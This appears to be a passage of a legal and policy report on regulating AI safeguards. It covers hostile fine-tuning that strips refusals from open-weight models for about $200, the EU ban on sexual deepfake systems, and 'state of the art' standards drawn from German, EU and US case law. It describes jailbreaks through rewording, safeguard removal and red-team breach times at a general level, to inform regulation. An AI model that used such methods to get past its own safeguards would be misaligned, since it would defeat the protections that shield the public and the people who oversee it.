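A legislature could write this kind of test into law, so that a regulator judges an open model by what it can do after a competent attacker has removed its safeguards. Filters and refusals would count for nothing in case C, where removing them costs $200. Filtered training data would count to the extent that it withstood the test. The UK AI Security Institute calls worst-case testing after hostile fine-tuning a "crucial step" for open releases, and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) accepts that a rigorous assessment should cover a reasonable range of ways a malicious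 party could feasibly modify the model. But in March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open model whose developer had reported such tests before release.

The rule would have to specify how strong an attacker to assume, because a model that is safe against an attacker with $200 may not be safe against one with a million dollars. The phrase "without requiring significant technical modification" in the EU ban on sexual deepfake systems raises a similar question.

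Even a test with a generous budget gives only a lower bound on the danger. Wallace and colleagues list several things that might have increased the capability they measured, including better data, better tools, and training on the documents that OpenAI had filtered out. Attackers will also have better methods in two years, and the published weights will still be available. A regulator would need to leave a margin for these improvements, and nobody knows how large it should be.

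Another objection is that the rule ignores the good that refusals do. They stop people who are merely curious or careless, and people who wouldn't go to the trouble of altering a model. This shouldn't count for much when a capability could kill thousands, since one determined group is enough to cause that harm. But it seems wrong to give refusals no credit when the harm comes from many casual users acting separately.

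### When customers fine-tune a hosted model

In case B the customer changes the model but never receives the weights. Hossain and colleagues explain that some defences work only during fine-tuning, such as mixing safety examples into the customer's data, while others repair the model afterwards. Both kinds require control over the process, which a developer has when it runs a fine-tuning service but not when it publishes the weights. The service provider can also keep its output filters running and withdraw a customer's version at any time.

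Screening the data isn't enough by itself, because harmless examples can accidentally weaken refusals and customers can disguise harmful ones. In several of the tampering studies that Casper and colleagues cite, researchers weakened safeguards through fine-tuning services.

A law could deal with this by requiring tests of the altered model with the provider's filters still in place, since that is what the customer gets. The provider would have to show that its safeguards hold on a range of altered versions, including some that testers altered as an attacker would. It is fair to hold the provider to that result because, unlike the publisher of an open model, it can still fix what goes wrong. If the service lets customers download the altered weights, the provider can no longer do so, and the law should treat the service like case C.

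Casper and colleagues also suggest that a developer can offer these fine-tuning services for some months and watch what people try to do with them before deciding whether to release the weights openly.

### Does a safeguard matter if an unprotected model is available?

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to the risk from existing models. If an equally capable model without safeguards is free to download, people refused by the new model can use that one instead. A strict safeguard on the new model then protects almost nobody, while still inconveniencing legitimate users.

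OpenAI relied partly on this argument when it released gpt-oss-120b. Its researchers, Wallace and colleagues, tested whether the release would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models, and found that on most tests another open model already scored at or near the same level. They didn't fine-tune the other models for harm, so they probably underestimated what those models could do. If so, gpt-oss-120b added even less to what open models could already do.

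The argument is sound for a single release, provided that the older model is as good at the same dangerous task and as easy to use. It fails when developers use it repeatedly. Suppose each new open model is 5% more capable than the best one before it, on some agreed scale. Every developer can truthfully say that its release changes little, yet after ten releases the best open model is 63% more capable than at the start. Nobody can undo this increase by withdrawing the earlier models. Wallace and colleagues warn of this problem and say that developers should consider absolute risk as well. Özcan and colleagues note that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release, so the least cautious developer may set the baseline for everyone.

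A legislature could let developers justify a release by comparing it with existing models, without letting each release justify a riskier one. It could measure every release against the models available on a fixed date, or accept comparisons only when the risk is below a fixed limit. The limit is probably better for mass-casualty weapons, since a fixed date soon becomes artificial. In either case, the developer should have to name the comparison model, and somebody should test both models with their safeguards removed.

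The argument doesn't yet apply to the most advanced hosted models, because no open model matches them. How long that lasts depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. O'Brien and colleagues gave 6 to 12 months in 2025. By October 2026, Maiwald and colleagues had warned that open models might spread the leading models' dual-use capabilities (those with both peaceful and harmful uses) "a few months" after those models' release.

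However, open models' lag in a particular dangerous capability can differ from their lag in general ability. If developers thoroughly filtered biology out of the training data, their open models could lag for years in that field while catching up in everything else. The UK AI Security Institute ranks filtering among the most important measures for open models, along with audits that give testers full access to the model.

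### Who answers for a modified model?

The EU's AI Act places its duties for general-purpose models on the "provider". *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) notes that a recital (an explanatory passage) of the Act refers to models that people modify or fine-tune "into new models". This implies that someone who modifies a model can become a provider too. Under an indicative threshold in the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a modifier becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

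The Commission's threshold is far too high to catch the removal of safeguards. The hostile fine-tuning in *Deep Ignorance* used about 300 million tokens on models trained on 550 billion, or about 1/1,800 as many. That is about 600 times below the threshold, and removing refusals takes much less training. The threshold sensibly exempts the many businesses that adapt models for harmless purposes, but it also exempts anyone who trains a dangerous model to comply with harmful requests.

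Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, propose a test that combines a computing threshold with "consequence scanning", a structured look at whether the change creates or increases a risk. Consequence scanning is the part that matters for safeguards, because removing them greatly increases risk but uses almost no computing, so a test that always required heavy computing as well would not cover removing them. They would use the same test in product liability, so that anyone who becomes a new provider under the AI Act also becomes a new manufacturer and may have to pay for harm that a defect causes. Small firms would get simpler compliance duties but keep their liability.

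Hacker and Holweg suggest deciding who caused a harmful output by keeping a copy of the original model and running the same test on it. If the original behaves properly, the fault probably lies with the modifier. This works well when a company fine-tunes a model badly for medical advice, but less well for refusals, because almost any original model would pass and its developer would escape responsibility for a weakness that everyone knew about. But Hacker and Holweg also tie liability to what a developer could foresee, and the developer in case C can foresee that someone will spend $200 to remove the safeguard. A court could reasonably hold the modifier responsible for removing the safeguard and the developer responsible for publishing a dangerous capability behind a safeguard that was so cheap to remove.

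Williams and colleagues expect rules on the original developers to be necessary. They would add duties for modifiers only where modifiers can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. Modifiers are numerous and scattered across the world, and many know too little about the underlying model to judge what they have changed. Direct duties could reach a company that sells an altered model under its own name, but are unlikely to reach someone who strips a model's safeguards at home to build a weapon. In that case, the law can best prevent harm before the original developer publishes the weights.

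## When are safeguards adequate under the EU ban on sexual deepfake systems?

The EU's ban on sexual deepfake systems applies to both hosted and published image generators, and the legality of most of them now depends on their safeguards. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 added the ban to Article 5 of the AI Act, which lists prohibited practices. The wording, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), sets no maximum failure rate and doesn't describe the attacker a safeguard has to withstand. Providers have to work out from words such as "reasonable", "adequate" and "reliably" whether they may sell their products.

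### What the ban covers

Article 5(1)(ba) concerns realistic images, videos, audio and similar material that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or show that person in sexually explicit activities, without the person's explicit consent. Article 5(1)(bb) concerns child sexual abuse material, regardless of consent. Both points prohibit placing on the market, putting into service or using a system that makes such material.

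Paragraph 1a narrows both prohibitions. A provider (roughly, the company that develops a system and supplies it) breaks the ban if the system's intended purpose is to make the banned material. An app that advertises undressing strangers would therefore break the ban even if a filter caught some requests. The provider of a general system, such as a chatbot that edits photographs, breaks the ban only if the material is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the safeguards are inadequate. In that case, according to *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026), the ban covers only the part of the system that generates the material. A chatbot with a badly protected image editor could presumably stay on sale if the provider removed the editor.

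The ban on use is narrower. It covers only a "deployer" who uses a system to make the banned material, and the Act's definition of a deployer excludes people acting in a personal, non-professional capacity. A teenager who uses a system at home to turn a classmate's photograph into a nude image may commit a crime under national law but isn't a deployer. The ban helps victims of that kind of abuse mainly by forcing providers to build better safeguards.

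A safeguard can satisfy the ban and still let through images that hurt people. In late December 2025, the AI company xAI gave its chatbot Grok a picture-editing function on the social network X, and users made huge numbers of sexualised pictures of women and girls. Seck and Maier (2026), in *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain*, point out that many of these pictures showed women in bikinis, which the proposed ban would not necessarily have covered. The final text still covers only images that show intimate parts or sexually explicit activity. Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Strip Muslim Women's Hijabs When Asked* (2026) describes tests by The Guardian in which several chatbots removed religious head coverings from simulated portraits but refused some requests to remove dresses. Removing a hijab without consent may be deeply humiliating, but hair is not an intimate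 part under the regulation, so these results don't suggest a breach.

### Foreseeable, reproducible and unmodified

An authority deciding whether the banned material is a foreseeable and reproducible outcome has to look at the system's design, training, architecture, capabilities and the functions it offers users. Since the Grok episode, no provider of a general photo editor can plausibly claim that it didn't foresee requests to undress people. Reproducibility is harder to judge. The word presumably excludes a result that nobody can get again, but image generators produce something different each time, so a method may work only occasionally.

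Reproducibility is better judged by whether an ordinary user with some patience could obtain the material again than by whether any single attempt will probably work. If a method succeeds in 1 attempt out of 50, a user who makes 100 independent attempts has about an 87% chance of getting at least one banned picture. Each attempt may take only a few seconds, so that outcome should count as reproducible.

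The outcome must also be possible "without requiring significant technical modification". Rewording a request until the model complies doesn't modify the system, so jailbreaks of this kind remain within the ban. If people can get the material only by significantly modifying the system, the second branch of the ban doesn't apply, however poor the safeguards are. This condition may decide the case for a generator whose weights are published, but it rarely matters for a hosted one, because users can't access the weights.

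### Two tests of adequacy

Recital 12 of the amending regulation lists measures that a provider could use, including cleaning the training data, refusal training, filters on prompts and outputs, restrictions on use, detection of abuse, and a procedure for acting on reports. The measures should be reasonable for the specific system. According to the recital's full text in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, they are adequate if they align with state-of-the-art measures and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the banned material.

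This combines a comparative test (the state of the art) with a test of results (preventing or sufficiently reducing the material). Suppose the best generators each let through 2% of attempts to undress a real person, and a new service matches that rate. If its users make 10,000 attempts a day, it produces about 200 banned pictures daily. The service passes the comparative test, but few people would call its safeguards reliable.

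The recital treats meeting both conditions as sufficient for adequacy but not as necessary, so a provider can try to show adequacy in some other way. Suppose a small company removes all nudity from its training data and blocks every uploaded photograph of a person. It has none of the latest filters, but testers can't get a single banned picture out of its system. If the recital required both conditions in every case, this company might fail for using old-fashioned methods that work, which would be absurd.

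The service with the 2% failure rate could try the same argument, but the article itself requires safeguards "to reliably prevent" the material. Recitals don't bind on their own, as *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* notes, though authorities and courts use them to interpret the articles. A court could reasonably use the recital's softer phrase, "sufficiently reduce", to interpret "reliably prevent", because no safeguard on a capable generator stops everything. It would be much harder to use the recital to excuse a safeguard that fails every day.

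The recital also calls for prevention or reduction "in each specific case". "Case" more likely means the particular system and its circumstances than a single request. If it meant a single request, one banned picture would show that the safeguards were inadequate, and there would be little point in allowing a provider merely to reduce the likelihood.

Under the article, a system with a foreseeable and reproducible banned output is lawful only if it has measures that are reasonable and adequate to reliably prevent that output. If every reasonable measure is too weak to do this, the system can't go on the market, even if no competitor does better. A provider could argue from Recital 14 that the law never requires more than reasonable effort, since the recital defends the ban as proportionate partly because it requires only "reasonable and adequate" measures from general providers. But reasonable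 effort doesn't satisfy the article if it doesn't reliably prevent the output.

The second reading fits the text better, and it gives the ban a risk floor, though not a numerical one. A company that can't stop its image editor from undressing real people can meet the floor by blocking photographs of people. Some users will lose a feature they like, but the company can still sell the rest of the product. A floor for a model's help with biology would be harder to meet this way, because dangerous and ordinary biology overlap so much.

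The ban gives providers a reason to block too much, because they can be fined for banned pictures that get through but not for refusing to make lawful ones. Recital 12 leaves several kinds of nudity outside the ban, including non-realistic art, medical simulations made with consent, and pictures that don't depict any identifiable person. The easiest way to comply may be to refuse all of them. Seck and Maier warned legislators to be realistic about this trade-off.

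### Correcting misuse after release

Adequate safeguards must also "correct observed or reported misuse". Recital 12 extends this to cases where someone gets around the safeguards. A hosted provider that learns of a working jailbreak and does nothing will therefore struggle to argue that its safeguards are adequate, even if they were excellent at launch. The recital suggests that providers that keep effective control over a system, such as those that offer it through a website, track how people misuse it, within the limits of privacy law.

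The article sets no deadline for corrections. A correction made after three days and one made after three months could both count, although the longer delay would expose far more people. Speed matters for sexual images because a correction does not help someone whose picture is already circulating.

It is also unclear whether a provider must keep correcting misuse after release. The acts the ban prohibits for providers, placing a system on the market and putting it into service, each happen at a particular moment, while misuse and correction come later. On a narrow reading, a provider only needs a working correction procedure on the day of release. On a broader reading, a provider breaks the ban if it keeps offering a system after it stops correcting misuse. The broader reading fits the ban's purpose much better for hosted systems, since a correction procedure protects people only if the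 provider follows it.

### From "effective" to "adequate"

Among the member states, Spain proposed the ban as an addition to a package meant to simplify the AI Act. In the Council of the European Union's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), Belgium, Ireland and Slovenia backed the aim, while Finland opposed additions, such as new prohibited practices, that could delay the package. The European Parliament (2026) adopted its own version in March, and negotiators reached a provisional deal in May. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) summarised the deal as banning systems placed on the market without "reasonable safety measures". The final regulation followed on 8 July.

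| | Parliament's version, March 2026 | Final text, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | "effective safety measures" | "reasonable and adequate" safeguards "to reliably prevent" the material |
| Role of safeguards | They exempt a provider or deployer from the ban | Their absence is part of what makes a general system illegal |
| After release | Avoid misuse "continuously" | "correct observed or reported misuse" |
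| Altered systems | No separate rule | The outcome must not require "significant technical modification" |

Although the final text replaces "effective" with "adequate", the phrase "reliably prevent" restores much of what "effective" would have required. Moving safeguards from an exemption into the definition of the offence may matter more. Under Parliament's version, a provider claiming the exemption would probably have had to show that its measures were effective, whereas under the final text an authority seeking to impose a fine presumably has to show that they were inadequate.

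However, the word "demonstrably" in recital 12 suggests that a provider should be able to produce evidence. A workable compromise could require the provider to hand over its test results and the authority to prove that they fall short. The provider knows its system far better than the authority does, and it should not benefit from having never tested it.

Parliament's "continuously" was also clearer than the final wording, because it would have settled the timing question in favour of a lasting duty. But Parliament's version had no limit for altered systems, so a publisher of weights could not have relied on its model being difficult to change.

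### How much failure should the law forgive?

During the negotiations, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) of AlgorithmWatch, a human rights organisation that supported the ban, argued in *Addition to the AI Act* that providers should not be liable for every conceivable use of their systems, because no provider can guarantee that nobody will get round its safeguards. They think the law should penalise providers that fail to build adequate safeguards, while systems whose safeguards people can bypass only with "considerable effort" should stay legal. They would hold a third party that removes the safeguards responsible for the new system. They also want safeguards to be as strict as possible, with regular tests and a channel for users to report weaknesses.

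Seck and Maier, of the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, agree that no safeguard can fully prevent the material. They worry that each provider will decide for itself what "effective" means. They wanted the law to require providers to explain in detail how their safeguards work and how effective they expect them to be, in a form that independent technologists could test.

These demands are compatible, and the first depends on the second. A law can sensibly allow rare failures only if someone has measured how rare they are. "Considerable effort" is also too vague unless someone specifies whose effort counts, because users discuss ways around safeguards in forums, as Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann themselves note.

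The final text includes most of what AlgorithmWatch asked for, since it allows for reasonable safeguards and for significant modification. It includes much less of what Seck and Maier asked for, because paragraph 1a sets no threshold and no duty to publish test results. The word "demonstrably" in the recital comes closest to their demand, but the recital doesn't specify to whom a provider must demonstrate anything.

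Independent testing is feasible for images of adults. Testers can use photographs of themselves, since they can consent, or simulated portraits, as The Guardian did. A simulated person isn't an identifiable natural person, so the resulting picture isn't banned, but a provider could object that its safeguards treat real faces differently. Testing for child sexual abuse material is harder, because producing it can be a crime even for a good purpose. Recital 13 leaves room for testing where national law provides a defence. Outsiders without such a defence can't safely check the safeguards against the worst material the ban covers.

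A legislature could avoid judging adequacy by making every banned picture a breach, whatever the provider had done to prevent it. This would favour victims and be simple to apply, since an authority would need only the picture to prove a breach. But even a careful provider could never be sure of complying while its product could depict people, so it would have good reason to remove that capability or leave the market. The EU rule leaves some uncertainty about what counts as adequate in order to keep useful image generators available.

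### Would today's hosted generators pass?

OpenAI and Google block prompts that ask for a real person to appear naked or in a sexual act. Köver gives these blocks as examples of the safeguards the ban refers to, but adds that people can get around them. Köver's evidence is an October 2026 Ars Technica report in which researchers said that new models from the two companies were easily tricked into making nudes.

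If users could still do this for identifiable people after 2 December, more or less at will and through wording alone, the outcome would be foreseeable and reproducible and would require no technical modification. The two companies would then have to rely on the adequacy of their safeguards. Those safeguards are probably close to the state of the art, which would help the companies under the comparative test, but not under the result test if "easily" was a fair description. However, nudes of invented adults would not breach the ban, and a weakness fixed in November shows little about a company's safeguards in December.

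The Guardian's tests are weaker evidence of whether safeguards are adequate, because they show only that several chatbots refused some straightforward requests. A regulator also needs to know how the chatbots respond to people who keep trying, since recital 12 requires providers to take foreseeable circumvention into account. Casual users cause much of the harm from sexual deepfakes, so a useful measure would be the share of ordinary people who manage to make one within, say, half an hour.

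A company that hosts an open model developed by others still controls the service and can put filters around the model. It can't reasonably use the model's openness as an excuse, because the service doesn't give users the weights. The same goes for the developer that runs the fine-tuning service in case B.

### Image models with open weights

Open image models, such as Stable Diffusion, are the hardest case. Köver reports that a person who deliberately modifies an open model, for example by removing its safeguards, is responsible for the result as a new system. Neither paragraph 1a nor recital 12 states this as directly. Even if it is correct, it establishes only who is responsible for the modified system, not whether the original was legal.

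Legislators evidently expected the ban to reach some open-source releases, since recital 12 mentions them when it discusses corrections. A publisher might still argue that it released only a model, because Article 5 bans systems and the Act treats a model as a component of a system. That argument would be very hard to make for anyone who packages the weights with a usable interface.

The next step is the gate for significant technical modification. Three invented models show how much depends on it:

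- The first can make sexual images of real people, and its only safeguard is a filter that users can switch off in the settings. Changing a setting is not a significant modification. The publisher foresees that people will do it, and a filter that they can switch off doesn't reliably prevent anything. This release should be illegal.
- The second has never seen nudity in training. A user would have to collect suitable pictures and train the model on them. That looks like a significant modification, so the release is probably legal, provided that testers confirm that the unaltered model can't make the material.
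- The third has the ability but refuses to use it, and about $200 of fine-tuning removes the refusals, as in case C. The legal answer depends on what "significant" measures. Retraining changes the weights themselves, so it is significant if the word refers to the kind of change. It may not be if the word refers to cost and difficulty.

For the third model, difficulty is the better measure. Recital 11 justifies the ban partly by pointing to abuse "at scale", and abuse reaches that scale when people without special skills can commit it. A change that takes $200 and some expertise would stop many of them at first, but once someone publishes an altered version, everyone else can just download it. An authority that looked only at what the first person needed to make the change would miss how most users get the material.

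Recital 12 makes allowance for open releases in its standard for corrective measures, which have to be reasonable in view of the system's "release and distribution strategy". A publisher can replace the files on its own page and warn people about a weakness, but it would be unreasonable to require it to repair copies that people have already downloaded. Without a stricter standard elsewhere, though, a provider could reduce its legal duties by choosing a form of release it can't reverse. The recital's definition of adequate preventive measures contains no such allowance, so an authority could fairly expect a publisher to do more before release to make up for how little it can do afterwards.

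Guidance could settle several of these points. The European Commission published draft guidelines on the day the ban took effect and is taking comments until 8 January 2027, according to its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*. The draft guidelines explain how the bans apply and supplement the existing guidelines on prohibited practices. Publishers of open models would find examples of modifications that do and don't count as significant more useful than another general definition. Courts can still disagree with the Commission's reading, and people can take alleged breaches directly to court as well as complain to the authorities.

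Until that happens, the maximum fine for guessing wrong depends heavily on a company's size. For large companies it is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but Jarovsky notes that for small and medium-sized enterprises it is whichever is lower. A company with a turnover of €10 billion therefore risks up to €700 million, while a small app maker with a turnover of €2 million risks at most €140,000. The lower cap makes sense for a small developer that misjudged an unclear standard, but it is a weak deterrent for a small company whose whole business is making fake nude images of people. Losing access to customers may matter more to such a company. The European Commission has already used a separate law, the Digital Services Act, to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they are doing to keep these apps away from users.

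## What does a duty to match the state of the art demand?

The EU ban measures an image generator's safeguards partly against the state of the art, and EU laws on data protection and telecoms networks use the same benchmark. But Schmitz, a legal scholar who has compared how EU legislation uses the phrase, says it has no standard legal definition. Schmitz argues that the EU can borrow one from Germany, whose Constitutional Court described three levels of strictness for technical standards in 1978.

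### Three levels of strictness

The German case concerned a nuclear reactor planned at Kalkar, a fast breeder that would produce plutonium as well as power. The owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued to have the reactor's first construction permit revoked. The Atomic Energy Act required the operator to take every precaution against damage that was necessary in the light of existing science and technology. An appeal court thought parliament should have set more concrete criteria for such a dangerous plant and referred the question to the Constitutional Court.

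In the German Constitutional Court's *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), the judges upheld the Act. They compared its wording with two weaker standards that a legislature could choose:

- Under "generally recognised rules of technology", an authority only has to find out what most practising engineers accept. This is easy to apply, but the rules lag behind new techniques.
- Under "state of the art", an authority can require a technique before the profession as a whole has accepted it. The standard keeps up with progress better, but agencies and courts find it harder to establish the facts.
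- Under "state of science and technology", an authority also has to consider what current science regards as necessary. The Atomic Energy Act uses this standard.

The choice of standard would matter for the four leading models that FAR.AI attacked in July 2026. Two were far better protected than the other two, so an authority would struggle to show that most developers accept strong filters as normal, and the developers of the less protected models might meet the lowest standard. Under the middle standard, the two better-protected models could be enough to show that the other developers had fallen behind.

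Lawyers don't fully agree on how well tested a technique has to be before it counts as state of the art. The Kalkar judges thought a technique didn't need practical confirmation. The University of Wuppertal's *Stand der Technik und Verhältnismäßigkeit*, a guide to German workplace safety law, requires successful trials in practice. *Rechtsgutachten Stand der Technik*, a legal opinion for Switzerland's environment office (BAFU), bases the decision on whether firms can use the technique in their operations at an economically acceptable cost.

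Anthropic's combination of a probe and a filter would probably qualify on any of these definitions, since it ran on real traffic for a month at low cost. The DETER training method, which researchers have tried only on models of up to about 1 billion parameters, would qualify on the loosest definition at most. The stricter view seems right for AI safeguards because defences against tampering have often looked strong until outsiders attacked them. "Proven" should therefore mean that someone other than the inventor has tried hard to break the technique.

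### A licence that the authority must refuse

Unlike the other two standards, the highest one sets a minimum level of safety even if meeting it isn't yet feasible, which matters a great deal for AI. *Risikovorsorge außerhalb des Störfallspektrums* (Roller 2002), a legal opinion on reactor safety, quotes the Constitutional Court's explanation that the operator has to take the precautions that are necessary according to the latest scientific knowledge. If engineers can't yet provide them, the authority may not grant the licence.

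The floor doesn't require zero risk. The judges accepted that an authority may license a plant even though nobody can rule out an accident with absolute certainty. But the probability of an accident must be as low as possible, and the worse the consequences would be, the lower it must be. The same reasoning would allow a filter that stops an AI model from writing insults to fail much more often than one that stops it from helping with pathogens.

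Roller explains that to meet this standard, the authority has to consider every scientifically defensible view, including minority views, and make the safer assumption where doubt remains. It doesn't have to follow every isolated opinion. In a 1985 ruling on a planned reactor at Wyhl, Germany's highest administrative court added that the authority can't rely on engineering experience alone and also has to consider dangers that are so far only theoretical.

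Under these rules, an AI developer couldn't defend weak safeguards by pointing out that nobody has yet made a biological weapon with a model's help. It also couldn't rely on *Deep Ignorance* alone to show that filtering training data makes a model resistant to tampering. Rosati and colleagues have argued that the resistance had a different cause, and until that dispute is settled, the authority would have to assume that filtering may protect less than it appears to.

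Roller doubts that the distinction between the three levels matters much in practice. That is plausible for mature engineering, where an authority will often consult the same experts and technical rules whichever phrase the statute uses. The distinction probably matters more for AI safeguards, because the best that developers can do may fall far short of what would be enough. Scientists would also find it harder to say what is necessary. Engineers can estimate how often a pipe will burst, but the failure rate of a filter depends on who attacks it and how persistent they are.

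The power to refuse comes from the words "science and technology". A legislature that writes only "state of the art" into a law has chosen the middle standard and needs a separate rule to set a minimum.

### Breaches and burdens of proof in security law

Article 32 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, shows how the middle standard applies to protection against attackers. It requires "controllers", the organisations that decide why and how to use personal data, to provide a level of security appropriate to the risk. They must take into account the state of the art, the cost of the measures, the kind of data use involved, and how likely and severe the harm to people might be. Because the state of the art is one factor among several, a village sports club doesn't need a bank's defences for its membership list, even though those defences exist.

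The EU's highest court had to apply this rule after a data breach at Bulgaria's National Revenue Agency. According to the court's press release, *Cybercrime* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2023), the media reported in July 2019 that intruders had broken into the agency's systems and that data on millions of people had appeared online. Many of the people affected sued for compensation, and one claim led to case C-340/21.

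The judges held that the breach didn't by itself show that the agency's measures were inadequate. The GDPR lets a controller avoid liability by proving that it was in no way responsible for the event that caused the damage. According to the law reporter ICLR, the judges reasoned that this defence would make no sense if controllers had to prevent every breach.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023) requires the data controller to prove that its security measures were appropriate. This is fair because the controller knows what it installed and tested, while the people whose data leaked usually don't. National courts must also examine the substance of the measures, including how the controller carried them out, and can't treat the existence of a security policy as enough.

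Both parts of the ruling suit AI safeguards. If a single successful attack proved a safeguard inadequate, even Anthropic's final filter system would count as inadequate, along with safeguards that anyone can bypass in minutes. But if the injured person had to prove that a safeguard was inadequate, a developer that had never tested its filters would be better off than one that had tested them and recorded their weaknesses.

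The ruling doesn't automatically extend beyond claims for compensation under the GDPR. Putting the burden of proof on the defendant is also harder to justify when an authority wants to impose a large fine.

Somebody also has to turn "state of the art" into instructions that a company can follow. Germany's cyber security office, the BSI, considers it impossible to describe the state of the art in general and conclusive terms, because the necessary measures depend on the case. Operators of critical infrastructure can write standards for their own sector and submit them to the BSI, which decides whether they are suitable. TeleTrusT, a German IT security association, has a guide, *State of the art*, that rates individual security measures by a published method, and it invites public comment when it updates the ratings. FAR.AI's minimum standard for hosted models could be the start of something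 similar for AI, though a regulator would want to check that industry hadn't written a standard to fit what it already did.

### What the Code of Practice requires

In recital (a) of the European Commission's Code of Practice, signatories recognise that appropriate measures will often require them to adopt "at least the state of the art", but they can use something less advanced if it "conclusively" rules out the risk. A model that had never learned any virology might qualify for this exception if attackers with a realistic budget couldn't teach it enough to be dangerous. An old filter on a highly capable model would not qualify, because no filter conclusively rules out misuse.

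Measure 5.1 requires a signatory's safety mitigations to be "appropriate, including sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)", and requires the signatory to consider "the model's release and distribution strategy" when choosing them. It doesn't use the phrase "state of the art". The Code is stricter about the methods developers use to study a risk, since it requires model evaluations, risk modelling and risk estimates to be at least state-of-the-art. A developer must therefore test its model about as well as anyone can, but its safeguards have to be good enough for the risk, which may mean doing more than its rivals or, occasionally, less.

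Commitment 4 determines what "good enough" means. For the main risks, including help with biological weapons, the developer must define measurable capability tiers, with at least one beyond what the current model has reached. The developer must describe the safeguards each tier requires and justify why the remaining risk would be acceptable. The safety margin must allow for circumvention, abilities that testers failed to draw out, and abilities that improve after the assessment.

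The duty to hold back a model with unacceptable risks, whatever rivals do, also applies when the developer can foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable. This is close to the Kalkar rule on refusing a licence, except that the developer decides and writes the criteria.

The developer must explain its safeguards to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Its report covers how the safeguards satisfy Measure 5.1, their limits, and which foreseeable changes would undermine the case for release. It also compares the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers have drawn out the model's full abilities. That comparison would be useful to a regulator because it shows how much of the claimed safety depends on the safeguards. Following the Code doesn't conclusively prove compliance with the AI Act, so the AI Office could still find that a signatory's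 criteria were too lax.

Under recital (f), safeguards that are more precise, and so cause fewer false refusals, count as an advance in the state of the art. An example is reducing biosecurity risks without unduly reducing useful biomedical abilities. On this view, a developer that makes its model harder to jailbreak by blocking all biology isn't necessarily ahead of one that blocks only the dangerous part.

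### Reasonable care in American law

American negligence law requires reasonable care, and what others in the industry do is evidence of whether a defendant took it. In March 1928 two tugs were towing barges of coal up the east coast when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. The tugs had no working radio, so their crews missed weather warnings that had led other tugs to take shelter. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time.

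In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court still held the tugs' owner liable. Judge Learned Hand wrote that common practice is usually reasonable, but that a whole industry may lag behind, and some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". An AI developer therefore can't be sure of winning a negligence case by showing that its filters were as weak as everyone else's.

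The ruling goes beyond industry custom but not as far as Kalkar's highest standard. Radios were cheap, reliable and on sale, and the owner had not supplied them. When no adequate precaution exists, the injured person has to argue that the defendant shouldn't have carried on the activity. Courts can accept that argument, but they are generally more comfortable deciding whether a defendant left out a particular precaution than whether a product should exist.

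*LabMD v. FTC* (2018) shows a different limit. An employee of LabMD, a small medical testing laboratory, had installed file-sharing software on a work computer, which exposed a file with personal information on about 9,300 patients. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, ordered the company to set up a "reasonably designed" security programme. A federal appeals court struck down the order because it didn't tell LabMD to do, or stop doing, anything specific. If the agency had later accused the company of disobeying, a judge would have had to choose between rival experts' views of what "reasonable" meant, and might have punished LabMD for guessing wrong.

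That decision concerned the wording of an order and left "reasonable care" in place as a general standard. It is compatible with Kalkar, where the German judges accepted open wording in a statute partly because rigid rules would hold back better protection. They left the authorities to decide what the wording required and to update those requirements as knowledge improved. A legislature could do the same for AI by putting "state of the art" in the statute and requiring regulators to issue precise orders.

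An order to "maintain reasonable safeguards against biological misuse" would risk the LabMD problem. An order to fix a named weakness within seven days, and then have an independent team spend 100 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, would largely avoid it, because the developer would know what it had to do and a court could tell whether it had done it.

### Applying the standard to the three cases

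In case A, testers need 40 hours to breach the hosted model. That figure means little without a comparison, and the testers who produced the published figures for other models may have had different skills and defined success differently. A regulator would want the same team to attack case A's model and its best competitors under the same rules.

Suppose that team needs 40 hours for case A and 100 hours for two similar models. The developer would then have to explain the gap. Cost would be a weak justification, since good filters are now cheap to run. A better one would be that its filters blocked far fewer legitimate requests, or that it found and repaired jailbreaks much faster. The developer would also need separate evidence for sexual images.

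Under Kalkar's highest standard, the authority would have to decide whether 40 hours of resistance, together with monitoring and repairs, was as much protection as science considered necessary for a model that can help a novice towards a biological weapon. Being as well protected as its competitors wouldn't be enough for the model to be approved. A breach costs $6,000, which many dangerous groups could afford, so approval would depend heavily on whether the developer could show that it would notice the attempt in time.

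The developer in case B, which sells a fine-tuning service, can't rely on a test of the unaltered model, because Measure 5.1 specifically mentions fine-tuning attacks. The state of the art is harder to establish here than in case A, because developers have published much less about the performance of protected fine-tuning services. When there is so little established practice, a regulator should give little weight to the fact that a developer does what others do.

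The result in Case C depends on what the regulator compares the model with. If the regulator compares it only with other open models, whose safeguards also fail under tampering, refusal training that anyone can remove for $200 may come close to the state of the art. If the regulator also considers other ways to provide access to the same model, the safeguards look far worse than those of a hosted service.

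The Code supports the wider comparison. Its examples of safety mitigations include limiting access to vetted users and initially not offering the weights for download. A publisher therefore has to consider keeping the weights private, which is a well-proven technique. The wider comparison isn't a ban on open models, since publishing the weights may be appropriate when the model has no serious dangerous capability.

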